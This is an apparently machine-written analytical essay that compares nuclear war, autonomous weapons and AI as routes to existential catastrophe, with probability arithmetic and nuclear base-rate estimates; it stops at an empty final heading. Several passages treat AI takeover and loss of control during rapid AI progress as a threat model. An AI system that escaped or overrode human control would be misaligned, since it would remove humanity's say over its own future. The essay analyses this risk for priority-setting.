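# Comparing nuclear war, autonomous weapons and other routes to existential catastrophe in a world transformed by AI

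## Decide what counts as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential, even if some people survive. For almost all of human history, only natural events such as asteroid impacts could have caused one. The atomic bomb added a man-made cause in 1945, and human activity has since added several more, including biological warfare, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, report a widespread view among researchers that this century is the riskiest humanity has faced, and that most of the risk now comes from people.

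During the Cold War, discussion of existential catastrophe was dominated by nuclear weapons. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord writes in *The precipice* (2020) that philosophers debated the subject as "nuclear ethics" and that the debate faded once the Cold War ended. Today the candidates include nuclear war, accidents with autonomous weapons, engineered pathogens, weapons that AI could make possible, misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) and seizures of power. Anyone with a limited budget has to decide which of these deserves the most attention, and the answer depends heavily on what they count as an existential catastrophe.

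### Four outcomes

Writers on existential risk agree that human extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, but they disagree about what else does. Vold and Harris found only one author who counts extinction alone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose papers of 2002 and 2013 supplied much of the vocabulary, sorted risks by scope (how many people a disaster reaches) and severity (how badly it affects them). An existential risk is extreme on both scales, because it reaches all or almost all future generations and brings death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life. For Ord, an existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential by locking humanity into a bad set of futures. He names three: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a world where civilisation survives "but locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

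The two accounts cover nearly the same events. Comparing weapons and AI requires separate names for four outcomes, all but the last of which are existential.

- Extinction is the death of every human being. An asteroid as large as the one that wiped out the dinosaurs 66 million years ago could cause it.
- Unrecoverable collapse is a loss of civilisation from which the survivors and their descendants never recover. A war and the famine after it might leave scattered groups who live on for thousands of years without ever rebuilding cities or science.
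- Permanent loss of control leaves people alive, perhaps billions of them, with no say over their future and no way to win it back. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, writing about Ord's book, gives the example of a totalitarian regime that spans the world.
- A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but leaves recovery possible. A pandemic that killed a third of the world's people, after which the rest rebuilt, would be one.

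Loss of human control to AI systems may not always be an existential catastrophe. AI systems could conceivably hold all the power and use it to give people excellent lives, and it is unclear how much potential humanity would then have lost. The term "AI takeover" therefore covers only the permanent loss of human control to AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests.

It is hard to say when a catastrophe has "permanently" destroyed humanity's prospects. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves) surveys the rival definitions and asks whether to judge a catastrophe ex post, by what actually follows it, or ex ante, by what one could expect at the time. Suppose a war leaves the survivors with a one-in-ten chance of ever rebuilding, and they do rebuild. Judged ex post, the war was a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Judged ex ante, it destroyed about nine-tenths of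 the expected value of the future, and some definitions would call that existential. The ex post reading is easier to use for estimating risks because it keeps the chance of recovery as a separate number that people can debate, while the ex ante reading builds that chance into the definition.

### How the outcome changes the ranking

In one hypothetical disaster, a nuclear war kills half of humanity, about four billion people, and the survivors need 500 years to rebuild. In another, a dictatorship conquers the whole world, killing ten million people, and then lasts forever because surveillance and automated policing make revolt impossible.

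The war kills 400 times as many people as the dictatorship, but the dictatorship causes the greater existential loss. Ord thinks our species could survive for billions of years. If it survived for even one billion, the war's 500-year delay would take up only one part in two million of that time, while the dictatorship would ruin nearly everything those years could have held.

Both rankings are defensible. The existential one assumes that the lives of people not yet born matter a great deal and that there could be an enormous number of them, and a reasonable person can reject these assumptions. Someone who cares mostly about people now alive, or who expects humanity's future to be short whatever happens, should rank by deaths and will put nuclear war first. But it is a mistake to mix the two measures, for example by citing a nuclear war's death toll as though it settled whether the war would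 be an existential catastrophe.

The example also assumes that the survivors recover. Whether they would is a factual question about food, climate and institutions, and if there is some chance that they would not, the war carries some existential risk.

### The chain of two probabilities

A simple calculation deals with that "some chance". For each route, meaning a distinct causal path that ends in existential catastrophe, the risk is the chance that the event happens times the chance that it is existential if it happens. In symbols, with E for the event and X for existential catastrophe by way of E:

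P(X) = P(E) × P(X | E)

The upright bar means "given". Suppose, purely for illustration, that some event has a 20% chance of happening in a century and a 1 in 200 chance of being existential if it does. Then the risk is 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000 per century. The remaining 19.9 percentage points cover the cases in which the event happens and humanity comes through, possibly after terrible losses. (Turning yearly risks into risks per century takes some care of its own.)

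A much rarer event can carry the same risk. If something has only a 0.2% chance of happening per century but is existential half the time, the existential risk is again 1 in 1,000. Writing down both probabilities shows where effort might help. For the more common event, food reserves that halved the chance of it becoming existential would cut existential risk as much as diplomacy that halved the chance of it happening, but only the diplomacy would also help prevent the far likelier disasters that humanity survives.

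Both links have to describe the same event, and combining estimates from different sources can break this rule. Suppose the 20% above is the chance of a large nuclear war, and the chance of any use of a nuclear weapon in war is 40%. If only large wars can be existential, the second link for the broader event must be 1 in 400, which keeps the product at 1 in 1,000. But someone who multiplies one expert's 40% for any nuclear use by another's 1 in 200 for a large war gets 1 in 500, which is double the right answer even though neither expert made an error.

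The second link also has no time limit. If a war this century causes the survivors' descendants to die out three centuries later, the war counts as an existential catastrophe.

Vold and Harris point out that existential catastrophes are unprecedented, so estimates of their probability are subjective and nobody can check them against a track record. This is a bigger problem for the second link than for the first, because there is some historical evidence about how often wars, accidents and epidemics happen, but none about how often they destroy humanity. Vold and Harris therefore decline to assign probabilities. Ord publishes his own and writes, of people who prefer vague words, "But I'd love to be pinned down". Ord's approach is better for setting priorities, since a budget implies some view of the odds whether or not its author writes them down. However, a single figure for the second link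 can look far more solid than it is.

### Routes and risk factors

A risk factor raises existential risk by making other routes to catastrophe more likely or more deadly, and some dangers matter mainly for this reason. Andy Fitch, who interviewed Ord for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, describes risk factors as things that will not bring about humanity's demise themselves but could leave humanity more susceptible to it.

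Nuclear war can be both a direct route to existential catastrophe and a risk factor for one. It is a direct route if soot from burning cities cools the planet, crops fail, and the famine kills everyone or leaves a remnant that never recovers. It is a risk factor if the damaged states survive, drop their agreements on AI safety, and rush to build AI systems that later escape human control. In the second case AI causes the catastrophe, so the loss belongs under the AI route, and the war makes the first step of that route more likely. Counting the loss under nuclear war as well would inflate the total risk.

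Vold and Harris, following Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, also distinguish direct from indirect extinction. A catastrophe can cause extinction directly, by killing everyone at once, or indirectly, by leaving survivors who can't sustain themselves and die out over time. A gamma-ray burst that struck the whole planet would be direct. Nuclear explosions would almost certainly miss many people, but they could make land uninhabitable and essentials scarce, and the shortages could kill the survivors over years. Experts give extinction from nuclear war a relatively low probability partly because it would be indirect. Nuclear war still counts as a route to extinction, rather than only a risk factor, as long as its own effects do the killing, however slowly. The length of that route belongs in the second link.

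AI can also be either a route to existential catastrophe or a risk factor for one. Vold and Harris sort its dangers into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended; misuse by people; and structural risks, in which the technology makes other things more dangerous by changing the political or military setting. An AI takeover that began as an accident would be a route, while warning software that gave leaders less time to decide on a nuclear launch would be a risk factor for nuclear war.

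### Autonomous weapons and weapons of mass destruction

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A munition that circles over an area and dives on any radar it detects is autonomous, but a drone that a pilot steers onto a target by video is not, no matter how much software helps it fly. The definition doesn't require advanced AI or depend on how many people the weapon can kill.

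A weapon of mass destruction lets a few people kill very many. In practice that usually means nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The criterion is the ratio of victims to attackers, so rifles don't qualify even though an army can kill millions with them.

A weapon can be both autonomous and a weapon of mass destruction. A very large swarm of armed drones would be both if a handful of people could release it and it then chose its own victims. A robot sentry gun is autonomous but kills on a small scale, while a nuclear missile that officers aim and launch is a weapon of mass destruction but isn't autonomous, because people choose the target. Whether an accident with autonomous weapons could be existential therefore depends a good deal on how many weapons are involved and what else they are connected to.

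### What "AI-transformed" means in late 2026

In a world transformed by AI, AI systems do much of the skilled work once done by people, including the research that produces better AI. By late 2026 that change was well under way in software and AI research. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, defines the usual measure, a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, timed by how long a human expert takes, that the model is expected to complete half the time. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's original plot had the horizon doubling every four months,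 according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the November update, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks, found some abilities still growing exponentially. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic, a leading developer, is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of that acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

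The twofold figure is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Progress is also uneven. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

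Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's tests with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, both at 80% success, and finds the extrapolated horizons 33 and 41 times too long. If horizons were growing equally fast on real work and on the tests, a factor of 33 would put real work about five doublings behind, or 20 months at four months per doubling. Naam thinks the gap is widening, which would make the delay longer. The trend within the tests does look robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the human timings behind it and never changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, though the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

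It is even less clear whether AI that improves AI will lead to runaway progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the Anthropic findings as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating up to superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts the company's view that catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July 2026 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Most of the AI danger in the comparison therefore comes from systems that nobody has built yet, and how much of it falls within a given period depends on when they are built.

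## Choose the period and convert yearly risk

Researchers quote some risks per year, some per century and some "by 2100", so comparing them requires converting them to the same period. The conversion is simple only if the risk stays constant, and advanced AI could change several of these risks quickly.

### From one year to many

The hazard rate of an event is the chance that it happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Call it p. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − p. If p stays the same, the chance of getting through two years is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one event in n years is whatever remains:

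P(at least one event in n years) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A risk of 1% a year gives a 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, chance over a century. Adding up the yearly risks is accurate enough only when the total is small. It would give 100% in this case, but for a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year it gives 10% over a century, close to the correct figure of 9.5%. The formula also works in reverse, so a 1 in 6 chance over a century corresponds to about 1 in 550 per year.

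If the rate varies, the cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the rates for each interval, and the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−H). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives an example with a constant hazard of 1% a month. Over twelve months, H is 0.12 and the probability is about 11%.

Anyone unsure of the yearly rate should convert each possible value to a risk over the whole period, then average the results. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be zero or 2% a year. The risk over a century is then either zero or 87%, which averages to 43%. Averaging the rates first gives 1% a year, or 63% over a century, which is too high.

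Humanity can also survive an event and then face it again. Suppose large wars have a hazard of 1% a year and 1 in 200 of them is existential. The chance of at least one large war in a century is 63%, and multiplying that by 1 in 200 gives an existential risk of 0.32%. This counts only the first war, so it is right if that war ends the danger for good. If the world instead returns to the same danger after every war it survives, the existential hazard is 0.01 × 0.005, or 1 in 20,000 per year, which comes to 0.50% over a century.

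### Standing risks and transition risks

A standing risk, such as the one posed by nuclear arsenals, recurs every year for as long as some condition lasts. Humanity faces a transition risk once, while passing through a change such as the arrival of superhuman AI. Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he called the two kinds "state" and "step" risks.

A standing risk can start out far smaller than a transition risk and still overtake it as it accumulates. A standing existential risk of s per period matches a 10% transition risk after n periods, where 1 − (1 − s)^n = 0.10. Solving for n gives ln(0.9) / ln(1 − s), or roughly 0.105 divided by s when s is small. A standing risk of 1 in 1,000 therefore matches the transition risk after about 105 years if it is a risk per year, but after about 105 centuries if it is a risk per century.

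| Time from the end of 2026 | Transition risk, run once | Standing risk, 1 in 1,000 per century | Standing risk, 1 in 1,000 per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 years (to 2100) | 10% | 0.07% | 7.1% |
| 105 years | 10% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1,000 years | 10% | 1% | 63% |
| 10,500 years | 10% | 10% | over 99.9% |

A ranking that stops at 2100 includes all of a transition risk, provided the transition comes by then, but only the first 74 years of a standing risk. If the standing risk is 1 in 1,000 per year, it overtakes the transition risk about 30 years after the cut-off, so the ranking depends on a date that people chose mainly because it is a round number. If the standing risk is 1 in 1,000 per century, the cut-off hardly matters, because the order would hold for ten thousand years. Today's arsenals are very unlikely to last that long in anything like their present form.

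Cumulative risk over a long period can also mislead anyone deciding what to do now. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) lists focusing on cumulative risk, rather than the risk in a given period, as a common mistake in valuing work to reduce existential risk. Suppose a treaty halves a standing risk of 1 in 1,000 per year for 20 years and then lapses. It averts about one percentage point of risk, however long the standing risk continues afterwards. Work that halved the 10% transition risk would avert five points. Long-run cumulative risk matters for a measure that permanently ends the standing risk, such as abolishing the arsenals and never rebuilding them.

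The period to 2100 is still a reasonable common choice, because many published estimates use it. But an estimate of a standing risk should also include, alongside the total to 2100, the yearly rate and some estimate of how long the condition behind the risk will last.

### What humanity's survival so far can tell us

Natural extinction is the standing risk with the longest record. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates limits on this risk from the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping us out each year, we would have had about a one in a million chance of surviving that long, so the paper rules out higher rates with near certainty. At 1 in 87,000 per year, the chance of survival would have been one in ten, which makes higher rates unlikely but not absurd.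 Using the roughly two-million-year record of the genus *Homo* lowers the weaker bound to 1 in 870,000 per year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 per century. The method covers unknown natural hazards as well as asteroids and supervolcanoes, because our ancestors lived through them all.

Survivorship bias could distort these bounds, because only a species that survived can look back and count the years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by modelling a step, such as the origin of language or writing, that humans had to take before anyone could study the question. When that step is a single chance event, the bounds shift by less than a factor of two, however rare the step is. If the extinction rate were high, only lineages that took the step unusually early would survive to study the question, and their scientists would look back on a shorter history than ours. The bias becomes severe only if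 observers need a long and nearly fixed time to appear. The researchers consider that implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread elsewhere.

The bounds apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history, so they don't limit the risks that people create. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and the same calculation over that period gives a one-in-ten bound of 2.8% per year, about 2,500 times weaker than the bound from 200,000 years. Superhuman AI has no track record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also consider the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, for which President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in 1,000 led to extinction, the extinction risk that year was still more than four times their most cautious bound on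 natural risk.

Some dangers are partly natural. For example, modern travel could spread a natural disease that would once have died out locally. But a yearly extinction risk above 1 in 1,000 from such a disease would mean that modern conditions have multiplied the natural risk at least 14 times, and perhaps 870 times.

### The "time of perils"

If man-made risk stayed high for ever, every standing risk would eventually overtake every transition risk, and humanity would almost certainly have a short future. Many people who think the risk is high now expect it to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the dangerous interval a "time of perils", and the philosophers Derek Parfit and Toby Ord have defended similar views. The claim has four premises:

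1. New technology has made existential risk high.
2. Some later development will bring the risk down.
3. That development will come soon, within a few centuries at most.
4. The risk will then fall to a very low level and stay there.

If all four are true, preventing a catastrophe now protects a very long future. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued against this reasoning in several papers. His *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) uses 20% per century as a rough figure for the high present risk, close to Ord's 1 in 6 by 2100.

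He accepts that figure for the sake of argument, then shows that it makes the future less valuable to protect. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he assumes that every century has the same value and risk. At 20% per century, the expected future is worth only four centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of one century, whether the risk started at 20% or 2%. Even a 90% cut in the risk of every future century would add just 45 centuries of value.

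Thorstad uses the first premise to object to the second. Technology made the present dangerous, and future technology will be far more powerful, so we should by default expect risk to rise. Anyone who expects it to fall needs to explain how people will learn to manage what they invent.

The length of the dangerous period matters because the chance of reaching safety shrinks with every dangerous century. If risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then 0.1%, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. The one who faces it for a weekend should spend heavily on staying alive, while the one who faces it for a year will almost certainly die and might as well enjoy the time left. The level of risk after the dangerous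 period matters about as much. With two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 1% instead of 0.1%, the cut is worth 1.6 centuries instead of 16.

So the case depends on what would bring the risk down, and Sagan and Ord both look to wisdom. Sagan warned that if we "accumulate only power and not wisdom, we will surely destroy ourselves", and Ord hopes that humanity will grow in virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad objects that neither explains why this growth should be large or fast. For a country with 5% of the world's people, he argues, uniting the world would multiply the population its government cares about by only 20, far less than the fall in risk that the argument requires. That calculation seems too narrow, because unity would also remove the rival states that build arsenals against each other. This could cut risk by much more than a change in how many people each government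 cares about. Thorstad's objection about missing detail is harder to answer, since nobody has shown how such unity would come about.

Others propose settling space, arguing that one disaster could not reach every settlement. Thorstad agrees that this would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts all natural risk over the next century at only 1 in 10,000, and an AI system able to take over the Earth, or terrorists able to infect everyone on it, could probably reach Mars too. Settlements around other stars might be far enough apart to have years of warning, but Thorstad expects it to take many millennia to establish them. A supporter can reply that AI might compress a century of technological progress into a decade and make those settlements possible much sooner, but the same progress would also bring new weapons sooner.

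AI is the most serious candidate, but Thorstad sets it aside in *High risk, low reward* as too large a subject for the paper. Aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues the goals people intend, could help states verify disarmament and catch new pathogens early. Bostrom has suggested that it might put civilisation under a single authority able to manage every existential risk. In the crossover calculation, accepting a 10% transition risk to permanently end a standing risk of 1 in 1,000 per year would improve the odds of survival over any period longer than about 105 years. However, a single authority that nobody can remove might be a permanent dictatorship, which itself counts as an existential catastrophe. If several rival powers had advanced AI instead, they might go on building weapons. The comparison also leaves out the option of waiting until the transition is safer.

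Bostrom (2026) has since made a related argument about timing in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The paper likens developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls support for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's paper weighs the interests of people now alive, whose lives are short even without a catastrophe, so its conclusion does not apply to a ranking by existential loss.

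Supporters of the time of perils hypothesis can also reply that it doesn't need to be probable. Thorstad's own model values the 10% cut at 160 centuries if two dangerous centuries are followed by a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century. Someone who gives that scenario a one-in-ten chance, and otherwise expects permanent danger, should still value the cut at 16 centuries or more. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Thorstad has shown that work on existential risk is pointless. But it also means that the value of the work depends mostly on a scenario its supporters may themselves think unlikely, and some people will reasonably distrust such reasoning.

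### Faster growth and total risk

Economists have offered the most detailed explanation of how risk could fall. Aschenbrenner argued in an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, that risk first rises and then falls as societies grow richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) rebuilt the argument in two stages in *Existential Risk and Growth*.

In the simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. The world passes through each level once, so the cumulative hazard is the hazard at each level times the years spent there, added over all levels. Moving faster lowers this total by reducing the years spent at each level. If a dangerous stretch of technology has a hazard of 0.2% a year, crossing it in 100 years carries an 18% risk, while crossing it in 50 years carries 9.5%. Stopping halfway would be the worst choice, because the hazard would continue until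 catastrophe came. Moving faster helps only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero, since otherwise catastrophe is certain at any speed.

The second stage gives a reason to expect safety. Society can give up some consumption in order to lower the hazard, which takes the form

δ = c × A^α × x^β

Here δ is the hazard rate, c is a constant, A is the level of technology, and x is the share of possible consumption that people enjoy. The exponent α measures how fast technology adds danger, and β measures how strongly sacrificing consumption reduces it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, so a society that put all its growth into safety could lower the hazard. While people are poor, they value extra consumption highly and give up none of it for safety, so the hazard rises with technology. As they grow rich, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose, so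 they spend more on safety and the hazard falls. Humanity then has a chance of surviving indefinitely, but only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough.

In the illustrative simulation, the yearly risk is about 0.1% today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and the chance of long-term survival is 65%. Even if every assumption holds, a sudden ten-year leap in technology today would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

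The main assumption is that governments respond to the danger as well as they could, given how much they value the future. Thorstad doubts this because safety benefits the whole world while each country pays for its own share, so countries will tend to spend too little on it. In the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter on Aschenbrenner's draft adds that fear of conquest can drive states to build dangerous technology however rich they become. That objection applies directly to nuclear weapons and military AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that poor policy could shrink or reverse their result.

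They also show how the favourable result could reverse. Suppose safety measures improve at their own pace, however fast dangerous technology advances. If the technology advances slowly enough, the measures catch up and humanity may survive, but a large enough acceleration makes catastrophe certain. The favourable result holds only if all technology speeds up together or policy compensates for the imbalance. In practice, governments can speed up vaccine development and delay tools for making pathogens, and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that such steering need not slow science as a whole.

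Thorstad had also objected that the danger in the early model came from consumption, when most of the feared risks come from technology itself. The 2024 model makes the hazard depend directly on technology, which answers that objection. It is a weaker answer to his example of asteroid deflection, a safety technology that someone could use to steer an asteroid towards the Earth. A later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. This is a strong argument against permanent stagnation, but a weaker one against a short, targeted delay to one dangerous technology.

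### When a year is the wrong unit

The argument for speed weakens when the danger comes from making new technology rather than from having it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider this case. If each discovery carries a fixed risk, doubling the pace doubles the yearly risk but halves the years needed to make the same discoveries, so the total risk stays the same. If hurrying makes each discovery more dangerous, perhaps because nobody has time to test it, faster progress raises the total. If society can guard against several discoveries at once with the effort needed for one, faster progress can lower it.

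If the risk per discovery is fixed and discoveries come twice as fast, the yearly risk doubles. Projecting the old yearly rate forward would then underestimate the risk of the coming decade. Risk per unit of technical change is the better measure here, because it stays constant when the pace changes. Suppose each doubling of METR's time horizon carried a 1% existential risk. At one doubling every four months, the yearly risk would be about 3%, and at twice that pace, about 6%.

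AI probably carries both kinds of risk. In Gan's model, the danger from having a powerful system grows every month, while the danger from training a stronger one grows with each gain in capability. Slowing down spreads the same gains over more months, which increases the first danger and leaves the second unchanged. During a pause, the second danger stops growing, but systems already in use remain dangerous. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) makes the same division and assigns half of the total risk to each.

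Gan's scenario covers 18 months of full-speed development, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. Gan puts the chance of losing control at 75%, a judgment taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), whose baseline is also 75%, puts three-quarters of the cumulative hazard in the last three months. The hazard therefore averages about 0.023 a month for the first 15 months and 0.35 a month after that. Projecting the early rate forward would give a 7% risk in the final three months, but the scenario implies 65%. The 75% is open to serious dispute, but the early rate would understate the later risk at any overall level of risk if most of the danger came late.

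More time also allows more safety research. *Agreements Have a Clock* estimates that a year of this research would multiply the hazard at every later level of capability by 0.36. A year's pause at the start would then cut the 75% to about 39%, plus any risk from existing systems during the pause. But that multiplier comes from fitting the model to forecasters' judgments, and as Gan says, nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides.

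Technical change has no natural unit, so two people who count it differently will get different rates of risk. A yearly rate is therefore better for nuclear arsenals, whose danger comes mostly from their continued existence, as long as analysts revise it when new technology changes how states control and target their weapons.

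## Estimate the chance of nuclear war

The chain of two probabilities works better for nuclear war than for the other man-made routes, because nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years and people have studied the danger for most of that time. Researchers estimate the first probability, the chance that a war happens, from the historical record, models of how a war could start, and forecasters' judgment. None of the estimates here account for AI.

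### One detonation, a regional war or a full exchange

"Nuclear war" can mean a single detonation in combat, a regional war in which India and Pakistan fire dozens of warheads at each other, or an exchange of thousands between great powers. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) counts any nuclear attack by one state on another as nuclear war. Its definition excludes nuclear terrorism, accidental explosions and launches that no government ordered, unless one of these sets off a war between states.

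Estimates of the chance of nuclear war can differ about tenfold depending on which event forecasters are asked about. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, gave a 25% chance that someone would detonate a nuclear weapon as an act of war by 2050. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in a tournament on existential risks how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. The median answer was 3.4% among specialists in catastrophic risk and 1.8% among superforecasters, people whose predictions beat those of experts and intelligence analysts in earlier contests.

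Forecasters expect a nuclear war, if one comes, to be fairly small. In November 2025, the median estimate on Metaculus was about 15 detonations by 2050 if there were any, with a range from 2 to 419. In early 2024, Metaculus users gave an 11% chance of more than 1,000 detonations, given at least one that killed someone. That would make a full exchange roughly a tenth as likely as any use, so two people who agree could still put the "risk of nuclear war" at 1% and 0.1% a year if one means any use and the other means a full exchange.

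### Eighty years without use

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. That gives 80 full calendar years, 1946 to 2025, with no use. Dividing zero by 80 would give a risk of zero, which nobody believes. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, avoids this. If an event has happened s times in n trials, its chance of happening in the next trial is

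(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With s = 0 and n = 80, the chance of nuclear use in the next year is 1/82, or about 1.2%.

The rule starts by treating every yearly rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely, then weights each rate by how well it fits the record. A rate of 1% a year would produce 80 years without nuclear war 45% of the time, but a rate of 10% would do so only about once in 4,600 tries, so it gets almost no weight. The weighted average of the rates is 1/82.

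There are two ways to turn this into a risk per century, and they give different answers. Holding the rate at 1/82 for 100 years gives a 71% chance of at least one use. Applying the rule afresh after each quiet year gives 55%, because the chance of no use is

81/82 × 82/83 × … × 180/181 = 81/181, or about 45%

The 71% figure is too high because it comes from averaging the possible rates before converting them to a risk per century. The 55% figure counts each further year without nuclear war as evidence that the rate is low. After 50 more such years, the rule would give a chance of 1/132 for the following year. For someone who knows only the record, the better estimate is therefore 55%, or about 48% for the period to 2100.

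These figures depend on seemingly minor choices. If the count starts in 1945, there is one year of use in 81, and the rule gives 2/83, or 2.4% a year. Leaving 1945 out is defensible, since only one country had the bomb and nobody could retaliate in kind, but it means starting the count just after the only year of use. With 1945 left out, the Jeffreys prior, a common alternative starting assumption that puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%, gives 0.6% a year.

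Eighty years is also too short to separate a moderate risk from a low one. An annual rate of 1 in 100 had a 45% chance of producing this record, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 had a 92% chance, so the record favours the lower rate by only two to one. Laplace's rule also gives the same 1.2% for any nuclear use, a regional nuclear war and a full exchange, because none of them has happened in that time, yet a full exchange must be less likely than nuclear use of any kind. The rule is therefore only a starting point for estimating the chance of any use, and an estimate for a larger war has to rest on other evidence.

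Survivorship bias affects the record of the largest wars most, since a war that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. It hardly affects the record of single detonations, which nearly everyone would survive, so the absence of small nuclear wars is real evidence that the risk of them is low. The absence of full exchanges is weaker evidence. If the chance of a full exchange were 2% a year, there would be a 20% chance of 80 years without one. If half of all full exchanges also left nobody able to study the question, then about 33% of the histories that still contain researchers would have had no full exchange, counting only the first war in each history. The absence of a full exchange is therefore weaker evidence against a 2% rate than the 20% figure suggests.

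### Fault trees

Engineers use fault trees to estimate the risk of accidents too rare to count, such as reactor meltdowns. They start from the accident and work backwards through the failures that would have to combine to cause it. For nuclear war, the calculation is

yearly rate of war = yearly rate of initiating events × chance that each later safeguard fails, given that the earlier ones have failed

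An initiating event might be a false alarm, a border clash or a coup. The method is appealing because initiating events are common enough to count.

Baum and colleagues built the broadest such model, drawing on the engineer Martin Hellman's 2008 work. It has 14 scenarios on two main branches. On one branch, a state intends to strike first, usually after a crisis or a conventional war has escalated. On the other, a state strikes first but believes it is retaliating, because a warning system has failed or it has mistaken a harmless event, an accident or a terrorist bomb for another state's attack. In the model, a state launches when its inclination to use nuclear weapons rises above its threshold for using them. Tension raises the inclination, and low-yield weapons may lower the threshold.

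A policy can make one kind of nuclear war less likely and another more likely. Keeping missiles ready to launch within minutes is supposed to deter a deliberate attack, but it also raises the chance of launching by mistake. Whether high alert is wise therefore depends on which kind of war is more likely. Baum and colleagues decline to estimate either probability because they think the numbers would require so much guesswork that they would probably be badly wrong.

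*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quantifies part of the second branch, false alarms between the United States and Russia. It treats alarms as a Poisson process, meaning they arrive at random around a steady average rate. In the American system, officers assess an alarm in a series of increasingly serious conferences, and a mistaken launch can happen only if the alarm passes all of them. The upper limit of the resulting estimate is 7% a year, which is hard to reconcile with 80 years without nuclear war. The main obstacle to estimating the risk is how little public information exists on how often alarms reached each stage in either country, as the paper's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) describes.

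A rough estimate for the other branch depends heavily on judgment. The Cuban Missile Crisis is the only crisis of its gravity in 80 years, a rate of 1.25% a year. If the chance of such a crisis leading to war is between one in three and even, as Kennedy estimated, the yearly chance of war by this path is 0.4% to 0.6%. Someone who thinks the real odds were 1 in 100, because both leaders were determined to avoid war, would get about 0.01%. These results differ by a factor of at least 33 solely because of the odds assigned to that crisis, which nobody can measure.

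### Near misses: danger or working safeguards?

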